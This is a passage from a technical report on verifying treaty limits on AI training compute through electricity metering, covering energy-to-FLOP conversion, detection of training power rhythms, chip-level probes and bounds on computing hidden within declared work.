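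Repeated operations need a rule as well. Training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, because fetching them from memory would be slower. The repeats use electricity, but the usual measure of a training run excludes them. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the number of repeats per unique operation, and note that a complete ban would make training considerably less efficient. A simpler rule would require the operator to declare the total number of operations with and without repeats. The verifier needs the first total to explain the energy use and the second to compare with a training limit.

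### How fast a megawatt cap loosens

A treaty could limit each site to 100 MW and leave the operator to choose its chips. The table shows how much computing that cap would allow after five years, under three estimates of how fast efficiency is improving. It gives each amount as the megawatts today's chips would need to match it.

| Trend in computing per joule | Yearly gain | Doubling time | 100 MW after five years |
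|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to B200, 16-bit | 31% | 31 months | as much as 380 MW today |
| Zheng and colleagues' fit, 16-bit | 45% | 22 months | as much as 640 MW today |
| Zheng and colleagues' fit, lowest precision | 72% | 15 months | as much as 1,500 MW today |

Zheng and colleagues find that the energy per 16-bit operation has fallen by about 31% a year since 2016, which means 45% more operations per joule each year. Their fit includes the large early gains from adding circuits specialised for AI. Their figures for the A100 and B200 give only 31% more operations per joule each year from 2020 to 2024. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a rate between the two. The fastest trend measures each chip at the lowest precision it supports. Operators keep moving to lower precision, so this trend may be the most realistic guide to what a cap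 would allow.

A fixed yearly adjustment to the energy cap would often be wrong, because chip efficiency improves in jumps. In Jouppi and colleagues' figures, performance per watt rose by only 6% between Google's TPU v4 (2021) and TPU v5p (2023). It then rose 5.6-fold by 2025, with half of that gain coming from the switch to 8-bit numbers. If the treaty had tightened the cap by 40% a year, the computing Google could do under it would have fallen between 2021 and 2023, then risen far more than the drafters intended.

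Computing per megawatt rises more slowly at existing sites than in new chips, because operators don't replace everything at once, but the change can still be large. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW of IT power. It projects a capacity of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt in about two years.

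### Weather, cooling and idle servers

The conversion factors also change from day to day at a single site. Cooling needs more electricity in hot weather, so a site might have a PUE of 1.1 in January and 1.3 in July. If its servers draw a constant 83 MW, the site meter reads about 91 MW in January and 108 MW in July. A verifier who used the yearly average of 1.2 for both months would conclude that computing had risen by 18% when it hadn't changed.

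Climate makes sites hard to compare. Donnellan and colleagues advise using PUE to follow one site over time or to look for trends in a large group, and warn against using it to compare a few facilities. They note that the most efficient cooling methods are not yet practical everywhere, and they expect a lot of building in deserts and the subtropics. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* notes that a site that evaporates water can often achieve a lower PUE. If a drought forces such a site to switch to dry cooling, its electricity use will rise without any extra computing. An operator should report such changes before the verifier asks about them.

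Heat also affects the chips themselves. When Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues explain that a chip's speed rises in proportion to its clock rate, but its power use rises faster. An operator that is short of electricity may therefore slow its chips down so that they do more computing per joule. This is a legitimate way to save power, but a conversion based on full speed will then underestimate the computing done.

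Idle servers make the estimate too high, since they use electricity without computing anything. Suppose an idle server draws 30% as much power as a busy one. Idle servers then use about 7% of the IT energy if they are idle a fifth of the time, and about 23% if they are idle half the time. The operator's job log, checked against the hourly readings, shows which hours to exclude.

### Why capacity or a yearly total is not enough

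Installed capacity is a poor guide to how much computing a site has done, though a limit on it is attractive because outsiders can estimate capacity from the cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI, data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A 100 MW site on reference accelerators could therefore do from 4.5 to 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, before allowing for other uncertainties.

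Capacity in megawatts doesn't even reliably rank sites by computing capacity. The New Carlisle campus has 1,037 MW of IT power, and Colossus 2, an xAI site in Memphis, has 946 MW. But Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has the computing capacity of 818,000 H100s and Colossus 2 that of 1,112,000, which is about 50% more per megawatt.

A yearly or monthly energy total does not show how fast the computing happened. A site that used 216 GWh in a year might have drawn 25 MW throughout, 100 MW for 90 days, or 1 GW for nine days. In all three cases, reference accelerators would perform 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than six months at 25 MW, which would give inspectors time to intervene, but only about five days at 1 GW.

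A yearly total also averages over every change in the factors. Baker and colleagues write the conversion as an integral, in which the verifier multiplies the power at each moment by the chips' efficiency at that moment and adds up the results. In practice, the verifier could do the calculation for each hour, using that hour's IT load and the chips installed at the time. If the operator replaced half its H100s with Rubin chips in October, a verifier working from the yearly total would have to guess how much of the energy each type of chip used.

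The verifier needs to know a site's capacity in order to judge how quickly the site could break a limit, and its hourly energy use in order to judge how much computing it has done.

### Capping energy or capping computing

The parties could avoid the conversion by writing the limit in megawatts or megawatt-hours. Inspectors could then check compliance to within about half a percent, and the parties wouldn't have to argue about utilisation or reveal how good their software is. An energy cap especially suits data halls that should be switched off and agreements that have to start quickly.

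The cap would loosen every year, however, and it would favour whichever party has the best chips. American export controls restrict which accelerators China can buy. If both countries accepted the same limit but one had only chips as efficient as the A100, a rival with Rubin chips would get about five times as much 16-bit computing from the same electricity, so the country with the less efficient chips would have good reason to refuse.

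A cap on computing treats old and new chips alike, so it doesn't loosen as chips improve, and it is closer to what the parties are worried about. It does loosen over time as researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. The drawback is that the conversion from energy to computing is uncertain. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP and the estimate for a site were 1.3 × 10^26, the verifier could not fairly accuse the operator on that evidence alone.

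The most workable approach is probably to set the limit in FLOP and convert it into an energy allowance for each type of chip. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 212 GWh on A100s, 117 GWh on H100s, 73 GWh on B200s and 43 GWh on Rubin chips with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers on Rubin, it takes 10 GWh. An operator that won't declare its chips or number format should get the smallest allowance on the list, which gives it a reason to declare them. The list should be in an annex that a technical committee can amend, since ratifying a new treaty for every chip would take too long.

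The committee could revise each figure on a different schedule. The verifier can calculate the PUE and the AI share every month from the meters. It should measure the IT power per accelerator when the operator installs a new type of server, and again after any major change to the power settings. The committee should review utilisation about once a year, or sooner if an operator reports a higher figure than the committee assumed. It doesn't need to review peak rates regularly, because the rate of an existing chip doesn't change. But it has to add each new accelerator before operators switch it on, or they could run it on an energy allowance meant for a slower chip.

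## Telling AI work from other loads behind the same meter

A data center's meter records the electricity used by everything on the site, which can include ordinary cloud servers, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, cooling and the equipment of several tenants. A steady draw of 30 MW could come from 18,000 reference accelerators, or from 6,000 of them and 20 MW of web servers. This uncertainty enters the conversion from energy to computing through the AI share of the IT load, which could be almost anything at a mixed site.

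### Sub-meters, tenant lists and equipment counts

The simplest remedies require no analysis of the load. The verifier can meter parts of the site separately, ask who rents each hall, or send inspectors to count the machines. The table applies these remedies to the 20,000-accelerator campus in the model declaration, assuming two halls in each of its four buildings and 32 accelerators in each rack.

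| Remedy | Cost | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meter on each hall | About 8 meters | Each hall's load over time | Different equipment within one hall |
| A meter on each rack | About 625 meters | Which racks are busy, and when | What the busy racks are computing |
| A tenant list | Some paperwork | Who rents each hall | What the tenant installed and runs |
| An equipment count | Days of inspectors' time | The type and number of machines | Whether they are on, and what they do |

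Hall meters are good value because a few of them can measure the AI halls' consumption separately from all other loads. Rack meters cost more than the table suggests. Many racks already contain power strips that measure consumption, but these send their readings to the operator's own software, so a verifier would need to install and inspect hundreds of sealed devices to get independent readings. Rack readings also reveal more than hall readings, because they show how the operator divides its chips between customers or projects.

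Metering the AI hall directly is better than metering everything else and subtracting it from the site total. If a steelworks draws 200 MW and houses 10 MW of accelerators, an error of 0.47% on the main meter is 0.94 MW, nearly a tenth of the computing load, while the same percentage error on a meter that covers only the accelerators is 0.047 MW.

A tenant list is very easy to obtain, but it isn't enough to distinguish AI work from other loads when a large cloud company runs web servers in one hall and trains models in the next. Counting equipment is more informative. Bitcoin mining machines can't train a model, however much power they draw, because their chips can do only one kind of calculation. Ordinary cloud servers rely on general-purpose processors, which are far too slow for a large training run. An inspector can recognise both types of machine on sight, as well as cooling equipment.

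Some loads use the same accelerators as AI training. Scientists run simulations on H100s, and film studios render images on similar chips. *Inference*, the use of a finished model to answer requests, is the hardest to distinguish from training because an operator can run it on the same chips that trained the model. Some proposed agreements restrict training but not inference, so the verifier has to find out what the accelerators are running.

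### The rhythm of training

Developers divide a large training run among thousands of accelerators. Each accelerator processes its share of a batch of data. They then exchange results, so that every copy of the model receives the same update, and start on the next batch. Each round, called an *iteration*, takes about a second. The accelerators draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they wait for the exchange to finish. Because they all wait at the same time, the whole run's power draw rises and falls with each iteration.

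The swings can be very large. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, gives the example of a job on 50,000 accelerators that draws 35 MW when computing and 7 MW when communicating. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume a smaller drop of about 30%, with computing taking up 55 to 80% of each iteration. Engineers also disagree on the direction of the change. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the communication phase as a brief spike in power followed by a fall, though the exact shape matters less to a verifier than its regular repetition.

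Unlike training, inference does not produce a regular cycle of power use, because users send requests at irregular times and the software adds and removes requests at every step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which inference servers rarely peaked together, so an operator could safely connect about 21% more of them than the supply's rating suggests. The margin was only about 3% for training servers, which do peak together. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) also distinguishes training from steady industrial plants, whose demand is smooth and changes slowly.

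The rhythm can be detected far from the chips. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that the same step in power appears at the racks, the substations and the grid connection because the whole job stays in lockstep. Server power supplies smooth the fastest changes, but only over about 50 milliseconds (*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, 2026), which is short compared with a one-second iteration. If one run spans several campuses, each should show the same rhythm at the same time, which could help a verifier that suspects an operator of splitting a forbidden run among declared sites.

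### Finding the rhythm at the site meter

A site's total energy use sets only a loose limit on how much computing could be hidden there. So in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether the pattern of power use over time can reveal training that an operator has declared as inference.

The researchers had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. One large job accounts for 90% of the peak AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is either training, based on Ko and Zhu's model, or inference. The detector must classify it from five minutes of readings.

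A real run doesn't keep perfect time. One slow chip delays all the others, and chips overheat or network links clog for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a method developed for passive sonar, which follows a faint tone as its pitch drifts. The detector cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures the strength of every rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), compared with the typical strength in that frame. Then it looks for the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

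score = (sum of the log strengths along the path − total frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

The path can follow a drifting rhythm in frequency steps of 1/16 Hz, but each step carries a one-point penalty, so jumping between random peaks adds little to the score. The detector reports training if the score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of recordings without the large training run would reach. In one example, an inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

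When the operator did not try to hide the runs, the detector caught every run whose rhythm drifted little or moderately, and 96% of runs with the most drift tested. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly regular runs, but only 23% once the rhythm drifted by a typical 0.4 Hz. Other work on the same meter did little to reduce detection, and the detector still found the large training run when that run's share of the AI power fell to 20%.

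### Why a billing meter misses it

This detection rate requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second, and to 32% when the meter read often enough but averaged over a full second, because an average over one whole cycle is nearly the same every time. Two readings a second is the bare minimum, and a meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 to cover the whole range of rhythms, so a treaty might as well specify 5 or 10.

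Billing meters are far slower. ERCOT's store one reading every 15 minutes, and the model declaration has one an hour. Fifteen minutes covers about 900 iterations, and averaging over them removes nearly all of the rhythm. The fraction of a swing that survives averaging is at most:

1 ÷ (π × frequency × averaging time)

Averaging over 900 seconds reduces a 1 Hz power swing to 0.035% of its original size. The 28 MW swing in the *EasyRider* example would appear in the billing data as a variation of about 10 kW. The metering equipment's normal error would be more than ten times as large.

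Hourly meter readings give some indication of the type of work. The power needed to answer user requests usually rises and falls with the time of day, whereas a long training run draws steady power for weeks. But cryptocurrency mining, scientific simulations and bulk inference jobs can also draw steady power, so a steady load is weak evidence of training.

The verifier's own sealed meter could take the faster readings alongside the utility's meter. They would be easy to store, since a day of readings at 2 Hz fits in less than a megabyte. But they would reveal even more confidential information than hourly readings, including how long a run's iterations take and how often it crashed. One solution would be for the sealed meter to run the detector itself and report only the score.

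### How much concealment costs

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways for an operator to disguise training, at 46 settings in total. The detector still caught at least 95% of the five-minute recordings at 43 of those settings. The best disguise they found, a variant tested separately, hid 73% of the recordings.

A large training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the verifier gets many chances to detect it. But the verifier can't raise an alarm at the first suspicious recording. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so with a false-alarm rate of 1% in each, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day.

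The paper's method instead combines evidence from successive recordings. For each recording, the verifier calculates *p*, the share of honest recordings that score at least as high, and multiplies a running total by 1 ÷ (2√p). A score that only 1% of honest recordings reach multiplies the total by 5, and a score that all of them reach halves it. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. Five consecutive recordings at the 1% level, which take 25 minutes, would be enough to trigger it. In theory, this rule keeps the chance of a false alarm at an honest site below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, it raised three false alarms.

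With this rule, the verifier caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Watching longer would catch few of the other 13%, because nearly all of them produced too little evidence for the total to grow.

The disguise makes the model improve less from the same amount of computing, though it doesn't slow the chips down. In a small test, the operator needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. Another disguise required 267% more, yet the verifier caught every such run within six hours. If the 93% figure held for a large model, a run that normally takes 10^26 FLOP would use about 226 GWh on the reference accelerator instead of 117 GWh. The operator would then have to falsely attribute nearly twice as much electricity to permitted work.

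It is far from certain that the figure holds. The test model had 30 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), while the largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion. A standard formula also predicted an overhead of 163% in a case where the measured overhead was 267%, so there is no reliable way yet to extrapolate to larger models. The operator could also reduce the overhead by adjusting its training settings, which brought the 93% down to 81%.

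### Other loads with the same rhythm

The detector responds to any load with a regular cycle of about the right length. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a non-AI program that repeats heavy calculations, a power controller that switches back and forth, and a regularly timed stream of requests to an AI model. Three classifiers more elaborate than the detector, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary inference, labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

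If two loads draw power in the same pattern, neither a more sensitive meter nor a better detector can tell them apart. Scientific computing is the main worry, because many simulations, like AI training, alternate between calculating a step and exchanging results between machines. This rhythm helps distinguish training from ordinary inference, but it helps much less at a site that also runs simulations. There, the verifier would need the job log and a way to check it, such as rerunning samples of the declared work.

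Electrical equipment can also produce rhythms. Power management on NVIDIA's A100 chip produces one at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varies, which is within the detector's range. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on separate chips are not synchronized. Their combined signal grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the training rhythm grows in proportion to the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, the training rhythm is therefore 100 times stronger relative to the controllers' signal than it is with one chip. Backup power units can oscillate too. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes an oscillation of 10 to 11 Hz that a facility's owner traced to such units, though that is too fast to be mistaken for training.

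Astronomers who search for gravitational waves keep a list of known false signals from their instruments. A verifier could make a similar list for each site, covering other loads that look like AI work, but would need access to the equipment.

The detector also can't determine how large a training run is or which of several runs it has found. If an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs, an alarm may come from permitted work.

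The larger weakness is that all of these detection rates come from a simulation. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements and found that it broadly resembled public power records, but they couldn't test it numerically because companies keep facility-scale data secret. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also lacks real-world data on these fluctuations. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with measurements. They deliberately made it noisy, which should make the test harder, but a real site might have regular patterns that they didn't think of. The false-alarm rate is therefore the least trustworthy result. A few weeks of fast readings from one cooperative data center would be more useful than further simulation.

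### Smoothing for the grid's sake

Honest operators may soon remove the rhythm for reasons unrelated to a treaty. Large, rapid swings can destabilise a power grid, and according to *EasyRider* some new data centers have failed to get permission because of them. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists three ways to reduce the swings: software that adjusts the work, chip settings that keep power from falling too far or changing too fast, and batteries or capacitors in the racks. With the *EasyRider* power supply, an 80% drop in power inside the rack reaches the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds, so a site meter would record little or no rhythm.

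Even sharing chips between different kinds of work can have some of this effect. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models training jobs that run on whatever capacity inference leaves free, and finds that the mixture smooths total power demand.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the storage equipment and the accelerators, where the load still swings. A meter on the storage equipment would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Both are practical if one large battery serves a hall. If the storage is inside each rack, the verifier has to measure there, and the cheap arrangement of a few meters per site no longer works. An agreement should therefore require operators to declare any smoothing equipment, including any they install later.

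### Measuring at the chip

Measurements close to the chip are more detailed, and researchers have tested them on real hardware. The table compares three such studies with the site-level methods.

| Method | Readings | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One every 15 minutes | Cannot see the rhythm | |
| Site meter, simulated (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least 2 per second | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | 87% of runs caught within a day |
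| Counters inside the chip (Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) | 1 per second | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Probe on the chip's power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*) | 10 million per second | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
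| Probe compared with declared work (Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) | 200,000 per second | At least 99.9% of hidden training flagged | No disguise designed to beat this detector |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't rank the methods.

Rahman and Tajdari address the confusion between loads most directly. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, including AI, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle machines. They need only one reading a second because each reading contains nine values, such as memory use, temperature and clock speed, in addition to power. They also point to a physical difference that is hard to disguise. Training takes about three times as much computing as inference for the same amount of text, because the chip also has to work out how to change the model.

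The classifier did worst, at 43 to 87%, against unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who knew how it worked. It still recognised at least 99.6% of training that ran on several chips at once, and a large run would need thousands of them. The false-alarm rate was about 3%, which on a campus of 20,000 chips would mean about 600 false alarms at any moment. The main drawback is that the operator could tamper with the chip's counters, and hardware that would prevent this doesn't exist yet.

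Gargiulo and Kulp avoid this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single H200, the H100's successor. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs for five seconds at a time. Training was recognizable mainly by a noticeable drop in current when the chip updates the model, a step that depends on memory speed. They took ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000. The four methods they tested for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69%.

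Their inference recordings cover a model reading a prompt but never generating an answer, though generating answers is a large part of a real service's work. Kimpson later applied two versions of their published classifier to his own recordings from an H200. One version labelled all of the prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A classifier that works well in one laboratory may need a lot of adjustment before it works elsewhere.

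In Kimpson's own method, the verifier records the chip's electrical current while it does the declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. The method doesn't need to recognise training. In Kimpson's test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Baker and colleagues had proposed a similar idea for compute accounting, in which the verifier counts the hours when a chip's physical signals match its declared work.

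An alarm from this monitor means only that the work is undeclared. The alarm was on almost constantly while the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. Operators at a shared site would therefore have to declare and record their simulations and rendering as well, which would be a burden for a cloud company whose customers run thousands of different programs. They would also need recordings from more than one day, because a monitor based on a single day's recording flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

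The recordings also have to be complete and genuine. If they leave out a kind of declared work, the monitor may raise constant false alarms, but then the verifier at least knows that something is wrong. Faulty recordings can also make the monitor miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work. Inspectors should therefore watch the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with known training work. This test work should closely resemble the declared work, because a faulty monitor may still catch obvious cases.

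Nobody has yet shown that these methods work across a whole data center. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters. If 20,000 chips were each monitored and each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm, but even a rate a hundred times lower would produce more than inspectors could investigate one by one. The verifier would have to look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run should cause. It could also start with fast meters on each hall and use chip probes only in halls whose readings don't match their declarations.

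## How much undeclared computing a correct reading still allows

A fast meter can help show what kind of work a site is doing, but checking a limit on computing also requires knowing how much work it does. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how many extra operations an operator could hide from a verifier who knows exactly how much energy a machine used, assuming the operator did all the work it declared. In the worst case for the chip they tested, the hidden operations could still outnumber those the chip could have performed at full speed in the declared number format.

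That result is much weaker than the earlier conversion from energy to FLOP, which was uncertain by about a third either way for 16-bit work. The earlier calculation was more precise because it assumed an honest operator.

### Why one reading fits many amounts of computing

A chip draws some power even when it isn't computing, because current leaks through its transistors and its memory stays on. The rest depends on the work:

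power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A meter measures only the total energy used. Suppose an accelerator uses 0.3 kWh (1.08 million joules) in an hour on top of its overhead. The chip did 5.4 × 10^17 operations if each takes 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and twice as many if each takes 1 picojoule. An NVIDIA A100 is fast enough for either, and if the chip works steadily, both cases produce the same flat line on the meter, however accurate the meter is.

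The operator controls the four things that determine the energy per operation: number format, memory use, voltage and clock speed. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers uses less energy than multiplying two 32-bit numbers because it takes much less circuitry. Fetching a number from the chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from the small memory next to the arithmetic circuits. The energy per operation also rises with the square of the voltage, and a faster clock speed usually requires a higher voltage.

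A chip's power use also depends on the data it processes. Transistors use energy when they switch, so a chip that multiplies zeros uses less than one whose inputs keep changing. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that random inputs take more power because they flip more bits from one clock cycle to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarises a test in which an A100 performed the same large multiplication with fixed and with random values. The random values raised average power by 67%, although the chip ran about 4% slower. A later study, which repeated some of its tests on an H100, found changes of nearly 40%.

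### The energy limit

Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a fraction of the machine's capacity, which is the number of operations the machine could do over the whole period at its peak rate in the declared format. They call the largest fraction that the reading cannot rule out *β* (beta). The declared work takes up a fraction *h* of the same capacity. If the operator declares a 16-bit training run at 40% utilisation for the whole period, *h* is 0.4.

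Undeclared computing can only add to the electricity reading, so only a high reading is suspicious. A verifier can't raise an alarm over a reading that could have occurred without undeclared computing. The highest such reading is the declared number of operations times the highest plausible energy per operation, plus the highest plausible overhead. If the declared work and the overhead actually used less energy than that, the difference could have powered undeclared computing.

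The hidden work is largest when every unknown takes the value that leaves the most room:

hidden operations ≤ (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Dividing both sides by the machine's capacity gives a straight line:

energy limit = s × h + b

The slope s is the range of energy per declared operation divided by the lowest energy per hidden operation. The intercept b comes from the overhead and is the amount of hidden work possible on a machine that declares no work. The line rises with h because every declared operation adds uncertainty about how much energy honest work should have used.

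### The capacity limit

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work that takes up 40% of the capacity needs at least 40% of the period, even at peak speed, so at most 60% is free. If the hidden work uses a faster format than the declared work, it can do more operations in that time:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

γ (gamma) is the chip's peak rate in the number format used for the hidden work, divided by its peak rate in the format used for the declared work. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations, so γ is 2 when the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work is 8-bit.

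Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies. Spare energy is useless to an operator with no time left on the chip, and spare time is useless if running the chip would push the reading too high. The energy limit rises with h while the capacity limit falls, so the worst case is where they meet:

β = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

### Measurements on an A100

To put numbers into the formula, Kimpson and colleagues timed large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI training, and measured their energy use. They tried all 60 combinations of five number formats, six patterns of data and two ways of using memory. Energy use ranged from 0.786 picojoules per operation for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much, for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible.

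| Factor | Highest ÷ lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.88 |
| Memory location | 1.04 |
| Voltage | about 1.5, assumed rather than measured |

The memory figure is probably low for many real jobs. Matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches, so fetching adds little energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues expect memory to matter much more for work that spends most of its time moving data.

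The number format affects the energy per operation most, but the verifier may be able to check the format used for the declared work. The headline calculation assumes that the verifier does this and that the declared format is 16-bit. The energy per declared operation then ranges only from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

Across five idle states, the chip's measured power ranged from 62.9 W, before any program had started on it, to 96.2 W, just after a heavy job. Allowing for a measurement error of 5% widens the difference from 33.3 W to 41.2 W. The chip's power fell from its highest idle level to 76.5 W over the next few readings, but a verifier can't tell from the meter which state the chip is in.

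The last input is the lowest energy per hidden operation. Kimpson and colleagues added known amounts of extra work to a fixed job and measured how much the total energy rose. They used this increase, rather than total energy divided by total operations, because hidden work on a running machine doesn't add to the overhead energy that the machine would use anyway. The result was 0.53 picojoules per 8-bit operation, and they used the lower confidence limit of 0.51.

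These measurements give:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The table shows how both limits change with the amount of declared work.

| Declared work, as a share of capacity | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Most hidden work possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
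| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

A value of 1.16 means that the verifier can't rule out hidden work amounting to 16% more operations than the chip could have done by running declared-format work at full speed for the entire period. This is possible because the hidden work uses a format that runs twice as fast. With 42% of the capacity taken up, 58% of the time is left, and 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

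Unfortunately, the worst case is close to normal operation. The reference accelerator runs at 40% utilisation, and the bound peaks at 42%.

The 0% row matters for agreements that would require an operator to stop using some of its chips. If a chip is declared idle but left switched on, the operator could hide work equal to about a quarter of the chip's capacity, because its idle power is so uncertain. Such agreements should therefore require operators to switch unused chips off.

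### How much of that room is real

The formula assumes that every unknown takes its most favourable value for the operator at the same time, which may not be possible on a real chip. To test how much work could be hidden, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs with the same declaration on an A100. One job in each pair did only the declared work, and the other also did hidden work. The largest amount of hidden work that still passed the energy test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, at a declared utilisation of about 22%, where the formula allows 0.72.

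So the true maximum for this chip, under the conditions tested, lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Part of the gap arises because the formula uses the manufacturer's peak rates, while the test programs reached only 247 trillion 16-bit and 308 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Using the measured rates instead lowers the upper bound from 1.16 to 0.91. But a skilled operator might write faster programs, so a verifier can't safely rely on 0.91.

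Even 0.41 of a large cluster's capacity is too much undeclared computing for an agreement to allow. A cluster of 10,000 A100s has a 16-bit capacity of about 8.1 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. If every chip behaved like the one tested, 0.41 of that would be 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than three times the limit of 10^24 FLOP for a training run in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

### Which extra checks help

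Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far the bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies the bound to the same 10,000 A100s.

| What the verifier adds | β | Possible hidden operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A check on the declared number format | 1.16 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Observation of clock speed and memory use | not calculated | |
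| Re-running the declared work | 0.34 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| An assumption that hidden work resembles the AI work tested | 0.071 | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| A narrower range for overhead | 0.059 | 4.8 × 10^23 |

Re-running the declared work appears to lower the bound most in absolute terms. The verifier runs the same program on the same data, using its own hardware, and measures the energy. It then has to allow only for the difference between its own machines and the operator's, rather than for every plausible energy use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Three more A100s gave results within 2 to 3% of the original chip's, and the calculation allows a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. Allowing 0.2 picojoules, a possible difference between manufacturers, would raise the bound from 0.34 to about 0.54.

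But the reduction depends on the clock speed, shown in the row above. If the operator ran the declared work at a lower voltage than the verifier did, the energy per operation could differ by a factor of about 1.5, and the bound would stay near 1.0. Re-running the work would then do almost nothing to lower the bound, though it would still help confirm that the declared work was genuine.

Verifiers currently have no reliable way to observe the clock speed. The chip could report it, but the operator controls the chip. The data center could fix the speed by policy, but someone would have to check that it did. An antenna near the rack might pick up the signal that a circuit emits at its clock frequency, and the verifier could then look up the corresponding voltage. The antenna seems the most promising option because it wouldn't depend on the operator's equipment, but nobody has yet shown that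 it works for verification.

The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the operator wants useful results. The figure of 0.51 picojoules is for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured part of a language model, Pythia-6.9B, processing real text with mostly 8-bit arithmetic. In the one of two configurations that used less energy, each extra operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. On a chip declared idle, the same change lowers the possible hidden work from 0.26 of capacity to about 0.05.

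A cheating state would presumably want its hidden operations to do something useful, but useful operations might use less than 2.53 picojoules each. The test covered two configurations of a single layer, which was processing text, not being trained. Kimpson and colleagues call the result a case study and don't claim that all useful computing takes this much energy.

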